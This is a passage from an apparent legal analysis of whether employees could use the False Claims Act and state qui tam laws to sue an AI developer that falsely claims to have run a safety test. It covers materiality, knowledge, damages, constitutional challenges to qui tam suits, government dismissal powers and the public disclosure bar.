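A breach of SB 53 is not enough by itself to support a False Claims Act suit. Suppose a developer skips a test, publishes a false summary of its risk assessment and sells the model only to private companies. California can seek a penalty, but the developer has not asked the United States for any money. The Act also covers people who avoid an existing obligation to pay the federal government, but an SB 53 penalty would go to California, and the developer would not owe it until a court imposed it.

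If a California agency bought the model, the state's False Claims Act might apply. It allows qui tam suits over state and local money, and gives relators 15 to 33 percent of the recovery if the authorities take over the case and 25 to 50 percent if they do not. New York and Illinois have similar laws. An employee whose company has no federal contracts may therefore want to find out whether any state agency is a customer.

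#### The falsehood

The report in the invented case contains an express false statement, but the developer's invoices might still be accurate, since the agency did receive access to the model. The relators would have to connect the report to the payments. They could argue that the developer used the report to win the contract, so that the fraud affects every later invoice. They could also rely on the part of the Act that prohibits a false record or statement material to a false claim.

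A developer that stays silent can also be liable in some circumstances. Justice Thomas (2016), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, explained when silence can create liability. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, using codes for specific kinds of therapy and staff, without revealing that many of its staff lacked the required licences. The teenager's mother and stepfather learned of this from a counsellor at the clinic and sued as relators.

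The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific claims about the goods or services and leaves out a violation that makes those claims misleading. If a vendor never did its safety evaluation, an invoice for "access to a model evaluated under the vendor's safety framework" would be a much better basis for a suit than one for "one year of model access," which might be too general.

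#### Materiality

A false statement is material if it tends to influence payment, or could do so. Thomas called this standard "demanding". If a contract labels a requirement a condition of payment, that is relevant to materiality but does not decide it. A false statement is also not material merely because the government could have refused to pay. The Court rejected the government's broader test. The government's lawyers had accepted during argument that, under that test, a health contractor could commit fraud by hiding its use of foreign staplers when the contract required American ones.

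The safety test in the invented case is probably more important than a stapler, but the relators would need evidence of how the agency treated it. The best evidence would be that the agency had rejected other models because they lacked the same test. Tender documents that gave points for safety testing would also help. If nobody at the agency read the report, the company could argue that the sentence did not influence the purchase.

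Materiality also depends on what the agency does after it learns of a violation. Thomas wrote that if the government pays in full despite actually knowing a requirement was violated, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. This could hurt relators in AI cases, because an agency may rely on a model too heavily to stop using it after A's disclosure, and so keep paying for it. A could reply that the agency had only an allegation at that point, and that it kept paying because switching would have been disruptive. Courts often distinguish an allegation from actual knowledge, but A's reply becomes weaker once investigators have confirmed that nobody ran the test.

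Fina and Suzor expect materiality to be hard to prove in AI cases because agencies knowingly accept some uncertainty about how models perform. Their argument is strongest when a relator complains that a model is less accurate than the company advertised. It is weaker when the complaint is about a false report of a test, since an agency that accepts some risk may still want to know whether anyone measured it.

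#### Knowledge

The leading decision on knowledge is the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Pharmacies had to tell federal health programmes their "usual and customary" prices. Two chains allegedly reported their list prices while selling the same drugs to many customers at a discount. A lower court ruled for the chains because a reasonable company could have read "usual and customary" their way. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that knowledge depended on what the companies themselves believed when they submitted the claims.

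A company acts knowingly if it knows its statement is false, if it is aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false and deliberately avoids checking, or if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement is false and submits the claim anyway. The relator does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

SuperValu would help the person suing if the developer defended the false sentence by stretching its meaning, for example by arguing that "completed a test" could refer to a shorter test on an earlier version of the model. Even a reasonable reading would not protect the company if its managers had believed at the time that the sentence was false. An email about how to hide the cancellation could therefore be decisive.

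The company might also argue that the people who knew about the cancellation were not involved in the sale. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a relator or the government cannot prove a company's knowledge just by adding up what different employees innocently knew. If the managers at A's meeting did not know about the federal sale, and the sales team honestly believed the report, the suit could fail. The relators would have a stronger case if a manager knew that federal customers would receive the report, or if someone in sales heard about the cancellation and decided not to ask about it.

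Fina and Suzor raise a different concern, that contractors may truthfully deny knowing about a model's flaws because nobody fully understands how it produces its answers. This could defeat a suit over hidden bias, for example. It is much less of a problem for a suit over a skipped test, because managers can know they cancelled a test without understanding how the model works.

### Safety terms in federal contracts

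The Act is more useful to insiders when contracts contain specific safety promises. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to Fina and Suzor. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which safety tests, if any, they require.

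Federal purchasing rules have begun to address AI. A White House memorandum of April 2025 calls for contract terms that let agencies keep testing and monitoring the AI systems they buy. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to require that large language models, which power most chatbots, be truthful and ideologically neutral. Guidance issued in December 2025 tells agencies to obtain documents such as model cards or system cards, in which developers usually summarise a model's testing.

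The December guidance may be the most useful of these for an insider. A system card on a company's website is a public statement, but once it is in an agency's purchasing file, it can also be evidence of what the agency relied on. However, an agency can obtain a card without requiring any particular test. If the contract does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, the relators have to prove from other evidence that the agency cared about those tests.

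Cybersecurity terms are older and more precise. Mayer Brown (2026) describes two clauses, FAR 52.204-21 and DFARS 252.204-7012, which require "basic" security for federal contractors' systems and "adequate" security for defence contractors'. In May 2025 a defence contractor and the company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million to settle a whistleblower's allegations that they had not complied. An AI developer that handles covered government information could face similar claims if it protects its systems poorly. But these clauses protect data, so a developer could comply with them without testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

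### The closest cases so far

The Justice Department does not appear to have announced a settlement over false claims about AI safety testing, although a suit filed in the past year could still be under seal. Fina and Suzor predict such suits but cite no existing case. Settlements over other products give some idea of how such a suit might go, but they are a weaker guide than judgments because no court has ruled on the allegations.

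A road-building case is the closest to the invented case of the skipped test. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over road projects in Ohio, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The government alleged that for more than a decade they had repeatedly skipped required tests of their asphalt mixes and submitted results copied from earlier tests. They had sent the results to the state's transportation department, but the federal government was helping to pay for the roads. The main difference is that the rules clearly required the asphalt tests before work began, whereas a federal AI contract may not mention the test that the developer skipped.

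Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, is a closer match because it is a technology company. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses. The relator, a former Illumina manager, received $1.9 million, or about 19 percent. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. This suggests that the government may act on a hidden risk before it causes harm, and an AI insider is most likely to face that situation.

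Smaller contractors can face such cases too. In June 2026 LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, agreed to pay $507,144 for knowingly failing to meet cybersecurity requirements in its Navy contracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) connects the case to growing scrutiny of contractors' security self-assessments. The government has a similar reason to care whether AI developers report their own test results honestly.

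The government chooses which contract terms to enforce, and safety may not be its priority. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million over allegations that it had falsely certified compliance with anti-discrimination requirements in its federal contracts, as Ward & Berry's *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026) reports. It was the first settlement under an initiative the Trump administration had launched a year earlier. The Justice Department could similarly pursue AI developers for breaking the neutrality requirement while showing little interest in missing safety tests.

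### What the invented case might be worth

Suppose the federal agency paid the developer $10 million for the model and can show that it would have paid nothing had it known about the skipped test. The Act triples the government's loss, so the developer would owe $30 million. The relators would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government intervened, and $7.5 million to $9 million if they won without it. The case would probably settle for less, often around twice the loss. If it settled for $20 million after the government intervened, the relators would receive $3 million to $5 million.

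The developer could also reduce the damages by reporting the violation itself. A court may award double instead of triple damages if a company gives the government everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and without knowing of an investigation. If A complained to the developer's lawyers before suing, the developer might do this. The government would then learn of the violation sooner, but A might lose the chance to become a relator.

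Proving that the government lost $10 million is harder, because the agency received a working model that its staff may have used productively for a year. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), the Second Circuit let the government recover three times the full amount of a research training grant, because it had received nothing of measurable value from a programme that differed from the one it had agreed to fund. But in the Science Applications case, the D.C. Circuit required proof that a consultant's undisclosed conflicts of interest had reduced the value of its work. The purchase of a useful AI model looks more like the consulting contract.

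The relators could argue that an untested model is worth less than a tested one, but developers do not normally sell both versions, so there are no market prices to compare. They could instead use the money the company saved by skipping the test, although that measures the company's gain better than the agency's loss. The table shows how much depends on this choice, assuming that an untested model would have cost 5 percent less and that the test would have cost $200,000. All the figures are invented.

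| Measure of the loss | Loss | Triple damages | Relators' share with intervention | Relators' share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contract price | $10 million | $30 million | $4.5–7.5 million | $7.5–9 million |
| 5 percent discount for an untested model | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $225,000–375,000 | $375,000–450,000 |
| Cost of the skipped test | $200,000 | $600,000 | $90,000–150,000 | $150,000–180,000 |

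Someone could also run the test during the lawsuit, if the developer had kept the original model. If the model passed, the company would argue that the agency had got what it paid for and lost nothing. If it failed so badly that the agency had to stop using it, the loss might approach the full price. The relators would therefore sue without knowing the test result, which could determine most of what the suit is worth. The risk of a severe accident, which makes a skipped test alarming, would barely affect the damages, because most of the harm would fall on the public and not on the agency's budget.

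The Act also imposes a civil penalty for each violation, even if the government lost no money. The statute sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled both amounts. If the developer sent 12 monthly invoices and a court counted each as a violation, even $30,000 per invoice would add only $360,000.

For some AI sales, a suit might recover little besides penalties. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their AI models for $1. Triple damages on such a sale would be $3, so a lawyer paid from the relator's share would have little reason to take the case.

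## The constitutional dispute and the government's power to end a private suit

Even if a relator has strong evidence and a large contract to sue over, a court might hold that Congress had no power to let private people sue for the government, or the Justice Department might decide to end the suit. These risks are connected because defenders of qui tam suits cite the government's power to end them when arguing that the suits are constitutional.

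### Suing over the government's loss

In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for the agency, accused it of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. Stevens had lost nothing himself, but he would collect a share of the recovery if he won. The Supreme Court held that this prospect alone did not give him standing, since a person who had bet on the result of a lawsuit would have the same kind of interest.

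The Court based standing on the law of assignment instead. Someone who buys an unpaid bill may sue the debtor, even though the debtor never harmed the buyer, because the right to sue passes with the bill. The Court reasoned that the False Claims Act similarly assigns part of the government's damages claim to the relator, who then sues over the government's injury. The Court also relied on the history of qui tam suits, which date back to thirteenth-century England and which the first US Congress authorized in several statutes. Stevens lost anyway, because the Court decided that a state agency is not a "person" whom a relator can sue under the Act. A private AI developer is a "person" under the Act, and A, B and C would have standing to sue it over the federal agency's purchase.

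### Penalties for violations that cost the state nothing

Suppose California amended SB 53 so that an employee could sue for its $1 million penalty and keep a quarter of it. It is less clear what claim the state would be assigning to the employee, because a skipped safety test costs the state no money. *Stevens* supports arguments both for and against allowing the assignment. The Court described two injuries to the United States, the money lost to fraud and the harm to its sovereignty when someone breaks its laws, and the second requires no financial loss. But the Court wrote of assigning a "damages claim", which does not describe a claim for a penalty.

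Federal appeals courts have since allowed relators to sue for penalties alone. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a patent lawyer sued the clothing company for selling bow ties marked with expired patents. A federal statute let anyone sue over false patent markings and split the penalty with the government. The Federal Circuit held that breaking the statute was itself an injury to the United States, and that the lawyer could sue over that injury as the government's assignee. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result under the False Claims Act in *United States ex rel. Bunk v. Gosselin World Wide Moving* (2013), where the relator sought penalties but no damages.

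These decisions would help an employee suing for a safety penalty, but the history of the patent statute is discouraging. After *Stauffer*, lawyers filed hundreds of suits over trivial markings, and in 2011 Congress abolished the private claim for the penalty. A similar bounty for AI safety might encourage people to search published safety frameworks for small discrepancies. *TransUnion*, the credit bureau case, may also make courts more cautious, because the Court objected to letting uninjured private plaintiffs police a company's general compliance with the law, although the case was not a qui tam suit.

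The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered a state version of the problem in *Magadia v. Wal-Mart Associates* (2021). Roderick Magadia had sued under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek the state's labour penalties. The court held that he lacked standing in federal court to bring one of his claims, over payments for missed meal breaks, because Walmart had not committed that violation against him personally.

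The judges accepted that the California law resembles a qui tam statute but thought it differed in important ways. The law gives part of the penalty to other employees, who are not parties to the suit. It also transfers the state's whole claim to the employee if the labour agency does not act, and the state does not keep the control that the federal government has over a relator. A legislature could avoid both problems in a safety law by copying the federal model, assigning the employee only a share of the claim and letting the Attorney General take over or end the suit.

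Magadia's meal-break claim survived, however, because the Ninth Circuit ordered it sent back to state court. The US Constitution's standing rules bind only federal courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), so states may let their own courts hear claims from people who have suffered no injury. If a developer moved an employee's suit to federal court and that court found no standing, it would normally have to send the case back. California could therefore create a private claim for safety penalties even if no federal court would hear it. The federal separation of powers would not prevent this either, because Article II limits Congress and not the states.

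### Three objections under Article II

In a footnote in *Stevens*, the Court expressed no view on whether qui tam suits violate Article II, which creates the presidency. Justice Thomas returned to the question in a 2023 dissent, placing the suits in a "constitutional Twilight Zone". Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in an appropriate case, according to National Law Review. Defendants now raise three objections.

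The first objection concerns the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint "officers of the United States". Under *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), an officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a continuing position established by law. Opponents argue that relators do both, yet nobody appoints them. A relator chooses the defendants, legal theories and arguments on appeal, and those choices can set precedent that binds the United States. The False Claims Act defines the position, and new relators keep filling it. Defenders reply that relators have no public authority because they pursue a private share of a claim, and that a role lasting for one lawsuit is not a continuing position. Either reply would defeat the objection, since an officer must meet both parts of the test.

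The Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to the president. Opponents argue that suing in the government's name to enforce public law is an executive power, so Congress could not give it to relators, who do not work for the president. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls relators "self-appointed bounty hunters" in a brief quoted by National Law Review. Defenders dispute that relators exercise executive power. They argue that a relator enforces an assigned interest, much as the buyer of a debt does, and that the founders did not see such suits as a threat to the president, since the first Congress authorised them.

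The assignment argument is strongest when the government has lost money and weaker when a relator seeks only a penalty, because punishing a breach of the law looks more like a public function. A suit over a model that an agency bought for $1 would be almost entirely about penalties, so it would be a poor case for defending the Act.

Under the Take Care Clause, the president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Opponents argue that this duty includes deciding which violations are worth pursuing. A relator can proceed after the Justice Department declines to join, and the president cannot remove a relator as he could a federal prosecutor, so he is responsible for law enforcement he does not direct. Defenders reply that he has enough control because the department sees every complaint before the defendant does and can take over, settle or dismiss the suit. This reply is strongest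 if dismissal is easy, but easier dismissal gives a relator less assurance that a politically unwelcome complaint will be heard.

Opponents also say that Congress has steadily weakened the president's control. Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions* describes a progressive encroachment on executive power from the 1863 Act to the 1986 amendments. But the 1863 Act gave the government no right to take over a relator's suit, and Congress did not add that right until 1943. The 1986 amendments increased relators' control, but they still have less than they had under the 1863 Act.

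### The Florida ruling and its reversal

In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of defrauding Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, by misreporting patients' diagnoses. The government declined to join the case, and she continued alone. On 30 September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it, becoming the first federal judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. Mizelle wrote that no one had appointed Zafirov to "the office of relator" and that she had "appointed herself" (quoted in Breen, Lee and Fundakowski, *How 11th Circs Qui Tam Review Could Affect FCA Litigation*). Holland & Knight (2026) count two such rulings, both by the same judge in Mizelle's district.

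The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed on 1 September 2026. It considered only whether a relator holds a continuing position. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists the court's four reasons for deciding that a relator does not: the role is temporary, it ends with the case, it brings at most one payment, and no one else can assume it. The judges relied partly on a nineteenth-century Supreme Court decision that a surgeon who examined pension applicants was not an officer, in part because the government paid him only when he did an examination.

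The defendants' best comparison was with the independent counsels who used to investigate senior officials. An independent counsel also handled a single matter, sometimes for years, and the Supreme Court treated the post as an office. The Eleventh Circuit answered that a successor could take over an independent counsel's work, while a relator's role is personal. A relator's estate can continue the case after the relator dies, but the court considered that the estate represents the relator and does not fill a vacant post, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026). The distinction is narrow, but the court's overall conclusion is convincing because a relator has no salary, workplace or permanent duties.

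The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it left the Vesting and Take Care objections for Mizelle to decide. She has already described a relator's work as "core executive power", so she may well accept one of those objections, which would probably lead to another appeal.

The losing defendants could also ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The usual 90-day deadline fell on 30 November 2026, but a justice can extend it, and a request for rehearing would restart the 90 days. By early December, neither a petition nor a new ruling by Mizelle appears to have been public. Arnold & Porter note that at least three justices have shown interest in the issue. The Court needs four votes to take a case. The justices may prefer to wait, because the Eleventh Circuit's decision restored the status quo and prevented the disagreement among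 appeals courts that Mizelle's view might have created.

### Where the question may come up next

The Third Circuit heard argument on all three clauses on 18 March 2026, in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products*, the drug company's appeal against the verdict that makes up much of the 2025 total for declined suits. The Justice Department has defended the qui tam provisions there, but it also told the court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the verdict should be re-examined, as Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al* records. After the argument the court appointed a special mediator, and the case was still pending in mid-October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). If the parties settle, the judges may never decide the constitutional question.

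Two of the three judges showed interest in a compromise. Judge Cindy Chung, joined by Judge Paul Matey, asked why the challengers were attacking every qui tam suit instead of only those that a relator pursues without the government. Mondaq reports that the challengers' lawyer conceded that government involvement lessens the constitutional concern, but argued that a relator's filing already forces the department to investigate and decide.

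Under such a ruling, A, B and C could still file and collect a share if the Justice Department took over their case, but they could no longer continue if it declined. In practice, their complaint would work much like a tip with a legal right to a reward. Relators in defence contract cases might lose little, since declined suits there recovered so little in 2025. The ruling would have a larger effect on cases that the government prefers not to pursue for policy reasons.

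In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, two judges want their court to reconsider its earlier approval of qui tam suits. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote separately in March 2025 about "constitutional flaws" that precedent prevented him from addressing. Judge James Ho wrote a similar opinion that November in *Gentry v. Encompass Health Rehabilitation Hospital of Pearland*, which the panel decided on other grounds (Higginbotham, 2025). Neither opinion changes the law, because a three-judge panel cannot overrule the full court. The Sixth Circuit refused to reopen the question in January 2026.

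So far, every federal appeals court to decide the issue has upheld the suits. The Ninth Circuit did so in *United States ex rel. Kelly v. Boeing* (1993), so employees who sued an AI developer in California would have a favourable precedent. The Act lets relators choose among the districts where a defendant does business, so a careful lawyer would probably avoid Judge Mizelle's district.

If the Supreme Court struck down the qui tam provisions, it would probably leave the rest of the Act in place, according to the Mondaq preview. The government could still sue the developer for fraud, and employees could still bring retaliation claims. But employees could no longer begin a fraud case themselves, and they might be unable to continue one that was already pending.

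### What *Polansky* allows the government to do

The dissent in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a case about dismissal, revived the constitutional debate. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, alleged that a consulting company had helped hospitals bill Medicare for inpatient care when cheaper outpatient treatment would have been enough. The government declined to intervene, and he spent years pursuing the case. The Justice Department later asked the court to dismiss it, having concluded that the demands on the department for documents and testimony, some of it privileged, outweighed the likely recovery.

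Polansky argued that the government had given up its power to end his suit by not intervening at the start. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that the government may end a suit over the relator's objection as long as it intervenes at some point, even years later. The relator must receive notice and a chance for a hearing.

The hearing does not give the relator much protection. Once the defendant has responded to the suit, the judge applies the ordinary rule for plaintiffs who want to drop their own lawsuits. The judge should normally grant the government's request if it reasonably argues that the burdens of the case outweigh its benefits, even if the relator credibly argues otherwise. The judge does not have to find that the allegations are false or the case weak. The government may not violate the relator's constitutional rights, but a relator would find it hard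 to prove that it had.

Justice Thomas, the sole dissenter, would have denied the government the power to dismiss a suit after declining to take it over. His reading would make relators more independent, and therefore more vulnerable to the constitutional objections he raised in the same opinion. An independent right to sue for employees would be vulnerable to the same objections.

In an internal memorandum of January 2018, the Justice Department listed its reasons for dismissing a private suit, including weak claims, high costs, interference with an agency's policies and the protection of classified information. The department has historically used this power in only a small proportion of cases. But several of these reasons could apply at once in a suit against an AI company that sells to defence or intelligence agencies.

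### *Jackson v. Ventavia*

The case closest to a dispute over safety testing concerns Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Ventavia Research Group ran three sites in the vaccine's final trial, and in September 2020 it hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. Her duties included training and quality assurance. Pfizer had recently agreed to deliver 100 million doses to the federal government if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved or authorised the vaccine.

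Within about two weeks, Jackson believed that the sites were breaking regulations and the trial's own rules. She raised this with her supervisors repeatedly and recommended that they stop enrolling volunteers until they had fixed the problems. She then reported her concerns to the FDA. Ventavia fired her the same day, telling her she was not a "good fit", and resumed enrolment the next day.

In January 2021 Jackson, as a relator, sued Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, which managed the trials for Pfizer. The government declined to intervene but reserved the right to do so later. It also filed a statement supporting the companies' motion to dismiss, which the court granted. The judge then let Jackson revise her complaint to add a theory of fraud in the inducement, meaning that the companies had won the government's business by deception. She alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated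 data and left out serious side effects. She argued that if the FDA had known, it would not have authorised the vaccine and the government would not have bought it.

This time the government intervened to end the suit. It argued that the claims lacked merit, relied on "misinformation" and were inconsistent with its public health policy, and that the litigation would burden the FDA and two government departments. The district court granted the request. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit affirmed. Judge Don Willett's opinion held that the lower court had acted "well within its discretion". Neither court decided whether the trial data were sound. According to pressecop24's *NEW ORLEANS*, a German news report, the appeals court's order is due to become final on 4 January 2027 unless Jackson obtains a rehearing.

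The dismissal stops Jackson from bringing the fraud claims again but does not stop the government. This could matter to an insider whose suit conflicts with one administration's policy, because a later administration could bring the claims itself. The Act allows at least six years from the violation, so the government would have until at least 2032 to sue over a false claim submitted in 2026. Jackson's claim was already nearly six years old when the appeals court ruled.

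The government's motion did not affect Jackson's retaliation claim, which belonged to her alone, but the claim failed because of how she had described her concerns. To win such a claim under the False Claims Act, an employee must show that she was trying to expose or stop fraud against the government, and that her employer knew this and punished her for it. Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains that Jackson had complained about trial rules and regulations but did not allege that she had connected them to false claims for federal money. She also did not allege that Ventavia knew about her report to the FDA when it fired her. The court found the timing "suspicious", but held that this could not make up for the missing allegations.

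The result seems harsh for someone who had been in the job for two weeks and may not have known how the government was paying for the vaccine. But it shows that employee A would need to complain about fraud against the government, not just about safety, to clearly qualify for protection under the Act. "We cancelled the test" is only a safety complaint, though SB 53 or another whistleblower law might protect it. Employee A would also need to say something like "a federal agency is paying us because our report says we ran it."

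### A suit over safety tests under a government that wants speed

The current administration has favoured rapid AI development, and its December 2025 order against state AI laws suggests how it might view a lawsuit that slowed a major supplier. After *Jackson*, the Justice Department could argue that a suit by A, B and C conflicted with this policy. It could also seek dismissal without citing the policy, by arguing that the developer's lawyers would demand records of how the agency chose and used the model, that some of those records were classified, and that the likely damages were too small to justify the trouble. *Polansky* requires only a reasonable argument of this kind, so the government could end an insider's case without admitting that it placed speed ahead of safety.

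The government's power to end a private suit extends beyond vaccine cases. On 1 December 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal, at the government's request, of a suit accusing defence contractors of charging inflated prices for replacement parts (Briseño, 2026, *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit*). The Pentagon is a major buyer of advanced AI and may be just as reluctant to see a relator examine those purchases in court.

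There are still good reasons to think a suit over a skipped test would fare better than Jackson's. She challenged the basis on which a federal regulator had authorised a product during a pandemic, and the government stood by that product. A, B and C would ask whether a company ran a test it told a customer it had run. A court could answer this without deciding whether the model is safe or whether the country should adopt AI quickly. An administration that wants to buy a lot of AI also has an interest in honest suppliers. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is mostly about removing obstacles to development, also calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

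The administration has supported whistleblowers in other areas too. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to promote qui tam cases with merit, although Morrison Foerster note that the order concerns federal benefit programmes. It does not cover AI suppliers, so it shows a general attitude to fraud more than a commitment to take up a case against one.

How the relators frame their complaint could therefore affect its chances. If they limit it to one false sentence, one contract and the managers who knew, the agency would have to produce little beyond its purchasing file. Arguing that the model is too dangerous to use would give the government a policy reason to object and require it to hand over more evidence. The narrower complaint would fit the Act better but might leave out the danger that made the employees come forward.

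If a California agency had also bought the model, a suit under the state's False Claims Act would at least partly avoid this problem, because the US Justice Department could not dismiss it. California's Attorney General could ask a court to dismiss the suit for good cause, but an attorney general who is already suing OpenAI over its safety statements would have less reason to protect a developer from such a claim.

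## When earlier publicity blocks a suit

A complaint from A, B and C could survive every constitutional challenge and still fail because some of what it alleges was already public. The False Claims Act rewards people for exposing fraud, so it limits suits by people who only repeat what others have published. This limit, called the public disclosure bar, is a particular concern at AI companies because they publish long safety reports and get frequent press coverage.

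### From a copied indictment to the present rule

The 1863 Act did not restrict where relators got their information, so one could base a suit on a public indictment. As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Silbersher v. Valeant Pharmaceuticals Int'l* (2024), federal prosecutors charged a group of electricians with colluding on bids for government contracts, and the electricians agreed to pay $54,000 in fines. A man named Hess then copied the indictment and sued them for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), the Supreme Court let his suit continue because the government stood to gain a net $150,000.

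Attorney General Francis Biddle asked Congress to abolish qui tam suits. Each house voted to do so, but in different sessions, according to *Modern Public Disclosure* (Nassar, 2023), a law review study of the bar. In 1943, Congress instead banned suits based on information the government already had. Courts applied the ban even when the information was in a federal file that no one had read. In *United States ex rel. Wisconsin v. Dean* (1984), an appeals court dismissed Wisconsin's suit even though the state itself had given the federal government the information. Under that rule, an employee who sent the government a tip could lose the right to sue over the same facts.

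In 1986, Congress replaced the ban with a less restrictive one, as the Third Circuit noted in *US ex rel. Moore & Co. v. Majestic Blue Fisheries* (2016). The new test was whether the facts had become public through certain sources, regardless of what officials knew. Congress revised this test in 2010. A court must now dismiss a suit if "substantially the same allegations or transactions" have already appeared in any of the following:

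- a federal court or agency hearing, if the government or its agent is one of the parties
- a report, hearing, audit or investigation by Congress, the Government Accountability Office or another federal body
- the news media.

There is an exception for an "original source", which can include a relator whose independent knowledge adds something important to the public account.

The 2010 revision also let the government override the bar. The old text, which the U.S. Code (2010) preserves in a note, denied courts jurisdiction over a barred suit, so a judge had to dismiss it even if the Justice Department wanted it to continue. Now the bar is a defence that the developer must raise, and the department can defeat it by opposing dismissal. An administration could use this power to keep an AI safety suit going, or it could ask a court to end one it disliked, as the government did in *Jackson*.

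Publicity can also reduce a relator's reward. If an original source's suit rests mainly on published information from someone else, and the government takes over the case, the court can award the relator at most 10 percent. On the $30 million judgment in the earlier example, the relators would receive no more than $3 million, instead of $4.5 million to $7.5 million.

### Which government records count

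Before 2010 it was unclear whether a state or local report could trigger the bar. In *Graham County Soil and Water Conservation District v. United States ex rel. Wilson* (2010), the Supreme Court held that it could. The decision applied only to older cases, because Congress had added the word "Federal" to the statute a week earlier. A report by a California agency therefore does not trigger the bar today, although a newspaper article about it can.

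Federal records can block a suit even if only one person has asked for them. In the Supreme Court's *Schindler Elevator Corp. v. United States ex rel. Kirk* (2011), Daniel Kirk accused his former employer of failing to file reports, required under its federal contracts, on how many veterans it employed. Kirk's wife had requested the reports from the Labor Department under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department replied that it had found none for five of the years she listed. The Court held that a written reply to such a request is a federal "report", and so are any records attached to it. Justice Thomas wrote that otherwise anyone could send requests until they found a contractor that had broken a rule, and then sue for a windfall.

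The 2010 revision did not change this result. In *Moore*, the Third Circuit treated replies to records requests as federal reports under the new text too, according to Troutman's *A Radical Overhaul*. Using a records request to confirm a suspicion is therefore risky for an AI employee. If C asked the agency for the developer's test results and the agency replied in writing that it had none, the developer could cite that reply as a public disclosure.

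Records from a private lawsuit do not trigger the bar on their own, because the government is not a party. In *Valeant*, one company had challenged another's patent before a federal board, and the Ninth Circuit held that this proceeding did not trigger the bar because the government was the judge and not a party. Similarly, if documents came out only in Elon Musk's federal suit against OpenAI, the court file would not trigger the bar, but press coverage of the documents could.

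### When public facts add up to fraud

For the bar to apply, a listed source must also reveal enough about the alleged fraud. Most courts decide what is enough with a formula from *United States ex rel. Springfield Terminal Railway v. Quinn* (1994), in which a railway accused an arbitrator of billing the government for days he had not worked. His pay vouchers and telephone records had emerged in an earlier lawsuit, but they looked innocent until the railway investigated them. The D.C. Circuit wrote the test as X + Y = Z, where X is the false version of the facts, Y is the true version, and Z is the conclusion that someone committed fraud. The bar applies if the listed sources reveal both X and Y or allege Z directly.

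In the invented case, X is the developer's published statement that it completed the test, and Y is the fact that nobody ran it. No outsider knows Y, but A's account of the meeting supplies it. On these facts, the bar should not apply to A.

Courts disagree about how much detail the public sources must contain. The drug company Valeant told the patent office in one application that taking a medicine with food made it more effective, and claimed in another to have discovered that the medicine worked without food. The relator, a patent lawyer, combined the two applications with other documents to argue that the company had knowingly obtained an invalid patent and then overcharged the government. The Ninth Circuit let him proceed because no public source had revealed that the company had taken conflicting positions, which was critical to showing what it knew. Valeant objected in its *Petition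 for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024) that a relator should not be able to avoid the bar by "stitching together" public disclosures.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *Relator, LLC v. Erskine*, decided in July 2026. A mortgage company had received a pandemic loan of nearly $5 million, and a federal website listed the loan with an industry code identifying the company as a lender. Most lenders were ineligible. The trial judge concluded that the website had revealed the fraud, but the appeals court disagreed because some lenders qualified for exceptions and the code did not show whether this company was one of them. The court assumed that the website was a federal report because both sides agreed it was. Online databases of federal contracts may also count as federal reports. If they do, a listing would publicly disclose a developer's sale to an agency but not any fraud in the sale.

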